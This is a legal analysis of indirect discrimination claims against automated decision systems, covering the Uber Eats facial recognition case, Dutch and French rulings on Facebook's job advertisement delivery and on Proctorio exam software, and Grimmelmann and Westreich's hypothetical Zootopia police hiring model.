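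If Uber was right, the software had not caused Manjang to lose his work, even if it performs badly on black faces in general. He therefore amended his claim to challenge the human checks as an alternative. Employment Judge Frazer allowed the amendment and refused to strike out the claim, because it would be unfair to decide before full disclosure whether Uber had applied any of the PCPs or whether one had caused the disadvantage.

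The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) describes Uber's "McFly" rule, which Uber disclosed only later. The rule deactivated an account after four suspicious logins if the courier had ever failed an identity check. By that description, the mistaken human check was a cause of the suspension after all. The judge still found it unclear how far facial recognition had contributed to the decision, and confirmed that the claim could go ahead. The judge also held that a one-off act can be a provision, criterion or practice (PCP), which might help an applicant whose employer used a model for a single round of hiring.

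The tribunal had set aside 17 days for a final hearing in November 2024, but BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) reports that the parties settled in late March. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Manjang received a payout and was still working for Uber Eats. The chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped fund his case, said that he should not have had to sue to understand the processes that affected his work. No tribunal decided whether the software was racially biased. Avado's *AI tribunal rulings regulatory action* warns that people often overstate the case, but it also says that Uber suspended him after he repeatedly failed the facial recognition checks. Uber denied this, and nobody ever established it.

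Manjang could cite research showing that facial recognition makes more errors with ethnic minorities, but he lacked a reliable account of what Uber had done to him. *Essop* does not help him there, because a claimant still has to prove that the employer applied the practice to her and that it caused her disadvantage. The woman who applied to the insurer is better placed because it rejected her under a single visible rule.

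*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) found no reported UK decision that examined discrimination by an algorithm in a comparable setting, and there seems to have been none since.

### The pool and the disadvantage

The pool is normally everyone the practice affects, which here means all 2,000 applicants whom the model scored. Limiting it to men and women with similar records, as the insurer might prefer, would be a mistake, because a model with no data on sex gives the same score to any two applicants with identical inputs. If the pool contained only people who matched on every input, no such model could ever put women at a disadvantage. The Employment Appeal Tribunal made a similar mistake with the prison chaplains when it left out those who had the head start. Whether different records justify different scores is a question for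 the justification stage.

Within that pool, the selection rates of 40 and 24 per cent should be enough to show that the cut-off puts women at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and Magnusson note that British courts are more flexible than American courts about statistical thresholds and often resist fixed ones. The size of the pool still matters. If the employer had shortlisted ten of 25 men and six of 25 women, the ratio would again be 0.6, but z would be only 1.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An applicant to a small firm may therefore need figures from the vendor's other customers.

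The claimant's own disadvantage is that she scored 57 and did not get an interview. This is the disadvantage her group is more likely to suffer, as failing the test was in *Essop*.

### But for the model

Any number of candidates could pass the Home Office test, so removing it "would solve the problem", as Lady Hale put it in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (Employment Cases Update, 2017). The insurer's shortlist, by contrast, has room for only 640 people, so 1,360 applicants will miss out on an interview whatever method it uses. Without the model, it would have used another method.

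If the claimant had to prove that the other method would have shortlisted her, her case would depend on what that method was. A lottery would have given each of the 760 rejected women a 32 per cent chance, so none of them could prove her case on the balance of probabilities, even though a lottery would on average have shortlisted 80 more women. If the insurer had instead taken the top 320 of each sex, the women ranked 241st to 320th among the women would have got interviews, and the other 680 rejected women would not. If it had gone back to human recruiters, nobody could say who would have been shortlisted.

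*Essop* offers a way to avoid this guesswork. Without the cut-off, the insurer would not have rejected her for scoring 57, and that should be enough to show that the practice put her at a disadvantage. The law already treats height rules this way. A woman of 1.65 metres rejected by a police force as too short does not have to show that she would otherwise have got the job.

The insurer can still try to show that it would have rejected her for an independent reason, such as not having a driving licence that the job requires. It should not be able to rely on her low score for this, because the parties dispute whether the score is fair. Her chance of getting the job would also affect her compensation. If the insurer fills 40 posts from its 640 interviews, an average interviewee has a 6 per cent chance of a job, so an award for lost earnings might be small.

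The insurer might also argue that the model has helped women, because its recruiters used to put only 200 women on a shortlist of 640. But section 19 compares women with men under the current practice, and women still do worse. The argument belongs at the justification stage, where it could be a good one, since human selection carries its own legal risks. Business Quarter's *Discrimination ruling exposes recruitment process failures* (2026) reports that an employment tribunal found failures in how an NHS trust assessed interviews and ordered it to pay a surgeon more than £101,000 for direct and indirect race discrimination in recruitment.

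### The father with a career gap

A father with a career gap may be able to claim too. Under section 19A of the *Equality Act 2010*, in force since January 2024, he must show that the practice puts women at a particular disadvantage and puts him at "substantively the same disadvantage". The employer can defend the practice as justified, as under section 19. Section 19A applies to age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation.

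DLA Piper's *Changes to the Equality Act with effect from 1 January 2024* (2024) explains that the amendments wrote decisions of the EU's Court of Justice into domestic law. One of those decisions was *CHEZ* (2015), in which a Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma could complain of discrimination because her meter was as far out of reach as her neighbours'.

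In the insurer's case, it is less obvious who shares the women's disadvantage. Suppose a father who spent three years at home scored 58. If the disadvantage is missing the shortlist, he shares it, but so do the other 599 rejected men, including those who never took time off work. A tribunal would probably not want to let them all claim. The natural way to exclude them is to read "substantively the same" as requiring that a man lost out for the same reason as the women.

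On that reading he would have to show that he missed out on the interview because of his career gap, perhaps by having the insurer score his application again without it. A new score of 63 would be good evidence of this. He would also have to show that career gaps partly explain why women do worse, and the insurer would point out that removing them adds only six women to the shortlist. The woman who scored 57 needs none of this evidence. An unexplained disadvantage may therefore be enough for her claim but not for his, and the wording of section 19A does not settle the matter.

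### Is an accurate model a justified one?

The insurer now has to justify the cut-off. Choosing applicants who will do the job well is clearly a legitimate aim. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Homer*, the cut-off must also be appropriate for achieving that aim and reasonably necessary. The tribunal weighs the employer's need against the harm to the group.

Suppose the insurer proves that 70 per cent of the trainees it hired with the model received good ratings after a year, compared with 55 per cent of those it hired before. This supports the claim that the model is an appropriate means, provided that the ratings measure performance. If managers underrate women, a model can predict the ratings accurately and still predict performance poorly.

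Sargeant and Magnusson express this kind of problem mathematically. They define the error for applicant *i* as

ε<sub>i</sub> = p̂(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) − p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub><sup>true</sup>),

where the first term is the model's estimate of the probability of the outcome and the second is the true probability, given everything that really affects it. Their standard, conditional estimation parity, requires that

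E[ε | x<sub>p</sub>, x<sub>l</sub>] = E[ε | x<sub>l</sub>],

where x<sub>p</sub> is the protected characteristic and x<sub>l</sub> stands for the legitimate inputs. In other words, among people with the same legitimate qualifications, the average error should not depend on sex. If equally qualified men and women each have a 60 per cent chance of doing well, and the model predicts 64 per cent for the men and 52 per cent for the women, it fails. If the women's true chance really is 52 per cent and the men's is 64, the model passes, even though it ranks women lower.

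The standard separates a model's mistakes from real differences between groups, but nobody can observe the true probabilities, as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge. They also apply the distinction too early. They write that disparities carry little legal weight until one accounts for legitimate differences, but an employer may have to justify a minimum height requirement even though men and women really do differ in average height. The distinction is more useful for deciding whether the insurer has a good defence.

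Even if the ratings were perfect, the insurer would still have to show that it needs the present model. It would struggle to do so if the vendor could supply a version that shortlists 300 women and whose trainees do well 69 per cent of the time. The present model's accuracy would still be 70 per cent, so the insurer cannot use that figure alone to show that the model is proportionate.

The tribunal would therefore have to consider alternatives. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that these should include using no algorithm, as well as using a less discriminatory one. The claimant can propose a work-sample test or a longer shortlist without knowing anything about the model. Only the insurer or its vendor can find out what a retrained version would do, and because the insurer has the burden of proof, its failure to investigate should count against it. Lady Hale's remarks on alternatives in *Naeem*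 support this, though they concerned a pay scale in transition, which she thought was perhaps an unusual case. Taking the top 320 of each sex is not a lawful alternative, because the 80 men who lost their interviews could claim direct discrimination, which the insurer could not justify.

It is less clear whether the insurer must also explain why the inputs predict performance, a duty that Grimmelmann and Westreich defend with their police hiring model. Sargeant and Magnusson come close to requiring this. They consider an input legitimate if it belongs in the true process that produces the outcome. Hair length may correlate with sex, but it has no place in a model of loan repayment. Yet they accept postcodes in flood insurance as a proxy for terrain, although a postcode would add nothing if the terrain were known. By the same reasoning, a career gap might be acceptable as a proxy for faded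 skills but not for being a woman, and an accuracy figure does not show which of these it is a proxy for.

They test their framework on a Finnish case in which a bank refused a man credit for online purchases. It scored applicants by how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and area, and did not ask about their income. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but found the method disproportionate. The bank had no evidence that it could infer anything about a particular resident's ability to repay from figures for the area. A woman with the man's details would have got the credit, and the law barred using sex in this way, whatever its predictive value. The insurer's case is harder because its model does not use protected characteristics directly. But the Finnish tribunal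 also objected to judging a person solely by a statistical model of how other people behave. A British tribunal would not have to follow that reasoning, but if one did, few employers could rely on a score alone.

British guidance from 2025 and 2026 deals mainly with data protection. Kingsley Napley (2026) explains that the old rules prohibited automated decision-making, with narrow exceptions. According to Maxwell's *You're hired*, organisations have been able to make significant decisions about people entirely by automated means since February 2026 if they apply safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. These safeguards could help the rejected woman find out what happened to her application, but permission to automate a decision under data protection law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

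The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, collected evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. In *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, it suggests that employers consider running trials and asking developers which demographic groups they trained a model on, whether they have found bias, and what fairness tests they have done. These suggestions do not define proportionality under the Equality Act, but the insurer could have obtained the evidence they describe before it used the model, and a tribunal might reasonably ask why it had not.

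## Job advertisements and exam software before European equality bodies

Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have ruled on automated systems that the complainants could not inspect, though no British tribunal has yet ruled on a recruitment model like the insurer's. An equality body is a public institution that investigates complaints of discrimination and publishes its conclusions, usually without the power to enforce them. In 2023 the Dutch body cleared a university's exam-monitoring software of race discrimination. In 2025 the Dutch and French bodies each found indirect sex discrimination in the way Facebook delivers job advertisements. In each case the complainants had enough evidence to require the operator to respond, and the result then depended largely on what the operator could show from its own data.

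### Who sees the advertisement for a mechanic

An employer that advertises a vacancy on Facebook pays for people to see it, but Facebook's algorithm determines who sees it. The campaign group Global Witness tested this by paying to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed. The advertisements had gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023) reports nine such advertisements in one round of tests that spring.

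Global Witness ran its tests in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across countries, men made up 90.9 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6 per cent of those who saw advertisements for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. For the French case, Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of the people who saw a childcare vacancy were women, and 85 per cent of those who saw a pilot vacancy were men. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a woman was about sixteen times as likely as a man to see the childcare vacancy, and a man nearly six times as likely as a woman to see the pilot vacancy.

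The skews run in opposite directions, so together they are much stronger evidence than either would be alone. If women had just been online more during the tests, they would have been the majority for the pilot's job too. Facebook's system must have been responding to something about the advertisements, but the tests could not show why. Perhaps women click on childcare vacancies more often and the algorithm learns from their clicks, or perhaps other advertisers were bidding more for the attention of one sex, which would make some viewers too expensive for certain vacancies.

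Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in June 2023. Their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, called the algorithm a "black box" in *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* and alleged discrimination by age as well as sex. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland, which is responsible for Facebook's advertisements in Europe, had discriminated indirectly by sex.

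Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* sets out the reasoning. Dutch equal treatment law covers services, and showing people job advertisements is a service, so the law applied to Meta even though it was not the employer. The test results raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, the EU term for roughly what British lawyers call a prima facie case. Meta had to rebut the presumption and failed. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to neutralise the effect, and that it had not shown that it did either.

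Meta publicly defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender and that anyone can look the advertisements up in its Ad Library. But Global Witness was complaining about how Facebook itself chooses who sees the advertisements, which restrictions on advertisers do not change. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that data on gender can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping.

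The French decision followed on 10 October 2025. The Défenseur des droits, an independent authority whose remit includes discrimination, held that the associations' test results raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. It also cited studies showing that algorithms can automate discrimination. It identified harm to both sexes, because each misses vacancies in jobs where the other predominates. Women also lose out on pay if the jobs they miss are better paid.

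Each sex loses out on different advertisements, so combining the audiences can hide the disadvantage to both. If the childcare and pilot vacancies had reached audiences of equal size, women would have made up 54.5 per cent of the combined audience. Meta could therefore have reported a nearly balanced audience for job advertisements as a whole while showing childcare vacancies mostly to women and pilot vacancies mostly to men. The Défenseur des droits treated the loss of each kind of opportunity as a disadvantage and did not offset one against the other. That seems right, since a woman who wants to become a pilot gains nothing from seeing more childcare vacancies.

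### Did the skew need an explanation?

According to the Défenseur des droits and the Dutch complainants' lawyers, neither body required the complainants to explain why ad delivery was skewed, and neither established the reason itself. The test results were enough to require an answer, much as the pass rates were in *Essop*.

The comparison with *Essop* has limits. Nobody could say why minority and older candidates failed the Home Office's test, but the Facebook cases had a likely explanation, since an algorithm that learns from clicks will tend to reproduce the preferences and habits of the people who click. The Dutch and French decisions therefore show that claimants need not prove the explanation, but they are weaker authority for a case without a plausible one.

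Meta's position also differs from that of the insurer whose recruitment model had no data on sex. A system that takes sex into account when choosing an audience might discriminate directly, and one passage of the French decision comes close to saying that Meta's did. In the translation given in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which is how lawyers ordinarily describe direct discrimination. Both bodies nevertheless classed the discrimination as indirect, perhaps because the complainants could prove the system's effect but not how it used data on gender.

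Neither decision is binding. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the Dutch Institute said Facebook must revise its algorithm. The Institute cannot compel Meta to do so, but a Dutch court that departs from one of its rulings is expected to explain why. The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta take whatever measures would ensure non-discriminatory delivery of job advertisements, and gave it three months. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can formally order it to act by a set date and, if it still does nothing, can put public pressure on it by naming it in a special report in France's official journal.

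NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reported that Meta rejected the French decision. The three-month period ended in January 2026. The Défenseur's annual report, published that April, records the recommendation but no change in Facebook's system. In October 2026, Bannor was still citing the Dutch ruling as official confirmation of the discrimination. No court appears to have reviewed either decision.

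### "Face not found"

Robin Pocornie, a black student, was taking a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the pandemic had moved most exams online. Students had to install Proctorio, a program meant to prevent cheating, and pass several checks before they could see the questions. One check used the webcam. Pocornie got the message "face not found", and the program logged her out several times. She suspected that it had trouble detecting dark skin.

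She could not examine Proctorio's software or find out how it had treated other students. She had only her own experience and published research showing that facial recognition generally performs worse on people with darker skin. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held in an interim ruling that this evidence raised a presumption of indirect race discrimination. Privacy-Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* reports that this was the first time anyone had substantiated a suspicion of algorithmic discrimination before the Institute, and that the university had ten weeks to prove the software had not discriminated. The Institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, thought the ruling important whatever the final result. Erasmus Magazine notes that the university had yet to defend itself.

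The research made Pocornie's suspicion credible, but it concerned facial recognition in general. Proctorio's software might have been better than average, or her difficulties might have had another cause. The university argued that problems with the program were universal, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), and submitted data on students' logins. The Institute concluded from the evidence that the software had not worked worse for Pocornie because of her skin colour, and rejected that part of her complaint on 17 October 2023. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) describes this ruling as non-binding as well.

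VU Amsterdam's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says that there was no discrimination "in this individual case". The qualification is important because one student's record is weak evidence of how software treats a group. Suppose a program fails to find the face in 2 per cent of checks on light-skinned students and 6 per cent of checks on dark-skinned ones. If each dark-skinned student goes through ten checks, about 54 per cent of them (0.94<sup>10</sup>) would pass every one, even though the program fails three times as often for their group.

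The same figures show why it is not enough for an operator to say that everyone has problems. Light-skinned students would also have many failures, and might account for most of them at a university where they are the large majority. Only failure *rates* by skin colour can show whether the burden falls equally. A university does not normally record skin colour, so it might have to ask volunteers to test the program, or get the vendor to do so.

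An operator can answer an indirect discrimination claim either with evidence about the group or, as *Essop* allows, with evidence that something else, such as a broken webcam, caused the claimant's own difficulty. The operator should make clear which kind of evidence it is offering.

Pocornie did win on another point. Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* reports that the Institute found that the university had discriminated against her in dealing with her complaint. An operator can thus discriminate in how it handles a complaint about its software even if the software does not discriminate. The finding resembles the duty to monitor that the Institute later imposed on Meta, although the university's failing began when a student complained, whereas Meta was supposed to look for stereotyping without waiting for a complaint.

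### Rebutting the disadvantage and justifying it

The university won by rebutting the presumption of discrimination. Because the Institute accepted that Pocornie's skin colour had not put her at a disadvantage, it did not have to decide whether using Proctorio was a proportionate way to prevent cheating. Had the presumption stood, the university would have had to justify the software. Preventing fraud in online exams is a legitimate aim, so the argument would have been about alternatives, such as letting a human invigilator admit students whose faces the program could not find.

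To rebut the complaint, Meta would have had to show that the test advertisements were unrepresentative. Global Witness had results for a limited number of vacancies, while Meta had delivery records for all of them. Only Meta could have proved that job advertisements in the Netherlands generally reached men and women equally, whatever the occupation, if that was the case. Without such proof, the Institute could reasonably treat the tests as representative. This did not punish Meta for secrecy, because the complainants had produced evidence of a skew and Meta, which was best placed to contradict it, had not done so successfully.

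Meta could instead have answered that women click on childcare vacancies much more often than men. If true, this would explain the disadvantage but not rebut it, because men would still miss the vacancies. Proving that its algorithm predicts clicks accurately would not help Meta at this stage either. If clicks are the target variable, a very accurate model may skew delivery more than a poor one, because it reproduces existing habits more closely.

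Both points concern justification. Meta could argue that employers have a legitimate interest in reaching people who are likely to apply, and that predicted clicks help them do so at lower cost. It would then have to show that this requires such a strong skew. A man who would make a good nursery worker may never have clicked on a childcare vacancy because Facebook never showed him one, so the click data partly reflect which advertisements the algorithm showed him before. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department, in which it agreed to develop a new way of delivering housing advertisements, also suggests that it could change the system. The Institute's finding of *prohibited* discrimination means that no justification succeeded.

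The Institute had dealt with users' preferences in September 2023, in a case about the dating app Breeze. Breeze was concerned that its matching algorithm, which learned from users' likes, might be disadvantaging people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background. The Institute told Breeze that it could, and had to, adapt the algorithm to prevent discrimination. An operator may therefore have to correct for preferences it did not create.

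### Evidence short of full statistics

Under the EU rule on the burden of proof, a claimant must present "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination has occurred. The directives that contain this rule let national law accept any kind of evidence of indirect discrimination, including statistics. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how the rule applies to claimants who cannot see the defendant's records.

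The closest precedent for a black-box algorithm is a Danish pay case from 1989, *Danfoss*. The company added supplements to basic pay for things such as flexibility and training, and its employees could not tell how it had calculated them. A union showed that, among 157 workers, men earned 6.85 per cent more than women on average. The Court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees shifts the burden of proof to the employer, so the union did not have to work out which supplement caused the gap. The employer must then show how it applied its criteria, which in practice forces it to make the system transparent.

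In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), which concerned fixed-term contracts at the Medical University of Vienna, the Court went further and held that a claimant need not produce statistics about the particular workers a rule affects if she cannot get them, or can get them only with difficulty. National labour market figures may then be enough. Pocornie's use of general research on facial recognition follows the same logic. Her case also shows the main weakness of general evidence, which can establish a presumption because nothing more specific is available but loses much of its force once the defendant produces specific evidence.

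In guidance for the Dutch labour inspectorate, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) restates its settled position that a recruitment procedure contributes to a presumption of discrimination if it is not systematic or if outsiders cannot understand or check it. An opaque procedure can shift the burden of proof to the employer only in combination with other facts. It would be harsh if opacity alone were enough, because every employer with a complicated model would have to defend itself against every rejected applicant.

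In a group action about discrimination against trade unionists, France's highest civil court likewise held that judges must consider the claimants' facts together instead of assessing each separately. It also held that the burden of proof shifts as it does in individual claims. Considering the facts together could help someone challenging an algorithm's decision with evidence of a modest disparity, an unexplained rejection and some research on similar software, none of which would suffice alone.

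### Access to the operator's data

A claimant may rely on incomplete evidence, but in *Kelly* (2011) the Court of Justice refused to recognise a general right to the rest. University College Dublin had refused Patrick Kelly a place on a master's course. He thought he was better qualified than some of the women it had accepted, and asked to see their applications. The Court held that the rule on burden of proof did not entitle him to them. It added that a refusal to disclose could make the rule ineffective in some cases, and left national courts to decide when.

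*Meister* (2012) concerned a software developer of Russian origin who applied twice for the same job with a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. The Court held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that a complete refusal of information may be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination, along with others such as whether the applicant clearly met the job's requirements. Asking for an employer's figures can therefore help a claimant even if she expects the employer to refuse.

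Data protection law gives a rejected job applicant firmer rights, though mostly to information about herself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her personal data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see. A job applicant might learn from such an explanation that a career gap had lowered her score, but not how many women the employer had rejected.

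EU legislators have addressed this problem for pay. Under a directive that member states had to implement by June 2026, workers can ask for the average pay, broken down by sex, of colleagues who do the same work or work of equal value. An employer that does not comply with its transparency duties may have to prove that it did not discriminate. Applicants scored by a recruitment model have no equivalent right to selection rates.

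Equality bodies can often find out more than claimants can. France's Défenseur des droits can obtain information from companies as well as public authorities, and it used outside researchers to investigate a French platform that pays people for small online tasks such as entering data. The researchers analysed the platform's algorithms and found an opaque system of certification and scoring that could take points from workers and so reduce their income. The Défenseur concluded that this created a risk of indirect discrimination against people in a vulnerable economic position. No worker had brought the case. The Défenseur had opened the investigation on its own initiative after France's data protection authority passed it information. An EU directive required all member states to give their equality bodies effective access to information by June 2026.

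Without such an investigation, outsiders have to test a system as Global Witness did. It could do so because anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook, and Facebook shows advertisers a breakdown of their audience by age and sex. The people who missed the vacancies could not have run such a test, since they did not know what Facebook had not shown them. A recruitment model is harder to test. A campaign group could send an employer hundreds of invented applications, but it would see only the rejections and invitations, and the employer might well notice.

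## Grimmelmann and Westreich's police hiring model

Even complete access to an employer's data may not reveal why a model works. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Daniel Westreich, an epidemiologist, invented a case to isolate this problem. Their essay, *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017), takes the form of a judgment by the Supreme Court of Zootopia, an American state whose inhabitants are all talking animals. Real federal law applies there, and the court has already held that Title VII's ban on race discrimination covers species. The Ruminant Defense League is suing the Zootopia Police Department (ZPD) over the model it uses to hire officers. Nobody disputes four facts:

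1. The model's scores correlate significantly with a reasonable measure of job performance.
2. The model does not explicitly consider an applicant's species.
3. It systematically favours carnivores over herbivores all the same.
4. Nobody has explained how or why it predicts performance, or how or why it disadvantages herbivores.

The last of these facts means that both the explanation of the prediction and the explanation of the disadvantage are missing.

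### How the ZPD built the model

An earlier lawsuit, *Hopps*, had exposed a long tradition of favouring carnivores for promotion. To settle it, the ZPD agreed to promote officers according to the Bellwether Index, which combines case closure rates, supervisors' ratings, civilian complaints and a standard exam. Applicants have not yet done the job, so their scores on the index have to be predicted.

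Officer Benjamin Clawhauser assembled the personnel files of all past and present employees, which held thousands of details about each one, such as education, credit score, best time over 100 metres, preferred snacks, home address, and favourite song by the pop singer Gazelle. He deleted species and the other protected characteristics and chose the Bellwether Index as the target variable. A data-mining procedure then produced a function that uses an applicant's details to predict their index after five years in the job, on a scale from 0 to 250. The ZPD hired applicants with a predicted index of at least 120.

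In the five years before the change, herbivores made up about the same proportion of new officers as of applicants. Afterwards, almost all new officers were carnivores.

Grimmelmann and Westreich ruled out the simpler objections to the model. The trial court rejected, on the evidence, the League's arguments that the ZPD had chosen the index or the cut-off to harm herbivores, that the files were inaccurate or too few, and that they reflected prejudice among the civilians who filed complaints. A model with these faults would challenge the law less, because correcting them would make it both more accurate and fairer, whereas accuracy and fairness seem to conflict in the ZPD's case.

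### Four officers

The parties agree that four officers represent all the training data. The table adds each officer's species group, which the model did not have, and two ways of choosing among the officers.

| Officer | Species group | Performance (Bellwether Index) | Model score | Hired at a score of 120? | Chosen at a performance of 130? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 | No | No |
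| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 | Yes | Yes |

The scores do predict performance. The two officers who scored 100 have an average index of 100, and the two who scored 150 have an average of 150. To find the correlation, one takes each officer's distance from the average, which is 125 for both performance and score. The products of the two distances add up to 2,500. The squared distances add up to 12,500 for performance and 2,500 for the scores. The correlation is therefore

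r = 2,500 / √(12,500 × 2,500) ≈ 0.45,

on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

But the scores match species perfectly, with both carnivores scoring 150 and both herbivores 100. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between officers in the same group. Amy and Charles have the same score, although his index is three times hers. Each score is the average performance of the officer's group, so a model given only an applicant's species group would produce the same numbers.

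Some common checks would not detect this. The model overestimates Amy by 50 points and underestimates Charles by 50, and it does the same with Bert and Denise. The average error is therefore zero for both herbivores and carnivores, so someone who looked only at average errors would conclude that the model is accurate for both groups.

With a cut-off of 120, the ZPD hires Bert and Denise, whose average performance is 150. Picking two of the four at random would give an average of 125, so the model is useful to the department. Hiring only carnivores would be equally useful, because it would pick the same two officers. Someone who knew how all four would perform and applied the typical promotion threshold of 130 would choose Charles and Denise, whose average is 175.

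The court had already allowed the ZPD to use the index for promotions, although carnivores average 50 points more than herbivores. In a year when the threshold is 170, only Denise is promoted, and Charles misses out because of his own record. When the model scores him as an applicant, he misses out because herbivores do worse on average, regardless of his own ability.

The court is willing to assume that the gap in the index is mainly a legacy of past discrimination. That would help explain why herbivores do worse under a model that predicts the index, but it would not show whether the model measures anything about applicants other than their species.

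### The courts' rulings

The trial court ruled for the ZPD without a trial. It held that using a model that does not take species into account could not be disparate treatment, and that the model's predictive power made it a business necessity even if it had a disparate impact.

The Court of Appeals agreed. It accepted the correlation between scores and performance as proof of business necessity, and the League could not identify an equally predictive but less discriminatory alternative. The judges sympathised with the League's complaint that they were asking it to improve an algorithm it had not created and did not understand, but they ruled against it. A dissenting judge would have found a disparate impact violation despite the correlation, and thought that knowingly continuing to use a biased model was disparate treatment.

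Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* prompted the essay, thought that existing American law required a result like the one the Court of Appeals reached. The essay's reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, likewise thought that the ZPD would seem to meet the traditional test, and that current doctrine does not take the lack of an explanation into account.

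The Supreme Court of Zootopia reversed the decision. It held that once a plaintiff has identified a disparate impact, an employer that relies on business necessity must explain why its model predicts performance, and that showing a correlation is not enough. The court reasoned that two very different models could produce the same correlation. One might measure characteristics that make a good police officer and happen to be more common among carnivores. Another might only detect species, and predict performance because carnivores have a higher index on average.

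The court illustrates the problem with a model that uses only home addresses. Bert, a polar bear, lives in Tundratown, and Denise, a dingo, lives on Outback Island. Applicants from those two districts get a score of 150, and everyone else gets 100. In the sample, this model would give the same scores as the ZPD's model, so it would predict performance equally well. But it measures nothing relevant to police work, and the court calls it "right for the wrong reason".

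Jotwell describes a similar difficulty in redistricting law. The US Constitution generally forbids legislators to draw districts based on race but not party. Because African Americans vote heavily Democratic, either motive could produce the same map, and courts have repeatedly had to determine which one did.

The court finds that the ZPD has not shown that its model detects anything other than species, and it sends the case back to the trial court so that the department can try to show this. It does not order the ZPD to hire more herbivores. Barocas and Selbst had feared that correcting a model like this would require deliberate rebalancing, which the real US Supreme Court had condemned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a city that discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Zootopia court's rule would let the ZPD keep a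 model that favours carnivores if it could explain the predictions in terms of something other than species.

### What counts as an explanation

The ZPD could identify the factors with the most weight in its model and explain how they relate to an officer's duties. This is easy for some factors. An animal that can run fast and far will be better at chasing criminals, so the 100-metre time clearly belongs in the model.

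The favourite song is harder. If two applicants otherwise have the same details as Clawhauser, the model predicts an index 1.8 points higher for the one whose favourite is "Try Everything". The court cannot see why, but it imagines evidence that could explain a link between musical taste and performance:

- Listening to up-tempo songs might motivate officers to exercise, which would make them better at pursuing suspects.
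- Officers who are already motivated to run hard might prefer up-tempo songs. Musical taste would then be only a sign of motivation, and the ZPD might do better to measure motivation directly.

In both cases, motivation is the hidden variable that connects songs with performance, and it is unrelated to species. A less innocent possibility is that carnivores like the song more. The model could add the same 1.8 points in all three cases, so the size of the effect does not show which explanation is right.

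The court prefers a causal account of this kind but does not make it "absolutely required", and it leaves unclear what the ZPD could offer instead. The ZPD might offer statistical evidence that officers with higher scores perform better within each species group, which would at least show that the model does more than detect species. But the court rejects the idea that purely statistical analysis can establish a model's validity.

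Evidence of this kind might not be enough. Suppose the model had instead given Amy 90, Charles 110, Bert 140 and Denise 160. The better officer in each group would now have the higher score, and the correlation with performance would rise to 0.75. At a cut-off of 120, however, the ZPD would still hire Bert and Denise and reject Charles. The scores would partly reflect individual merit, but species would still determine who got the job. Perhaps the court means that the ZPD need only show why the most heavily weighted factors are relevant to police work, without tracing every step from an applicant's details to good performance.

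### Why the employer has to explain

The court puts this burden on the ZPD mainly because the department has the training data, the algorithms and the model's decisions, while applicants cannot observe how the model works. If nobody understands the model, the party best placed to find out how it works should bear the burden. The League received the training data during the lawsuit, but it could not change the model or the way the ZPD used it.

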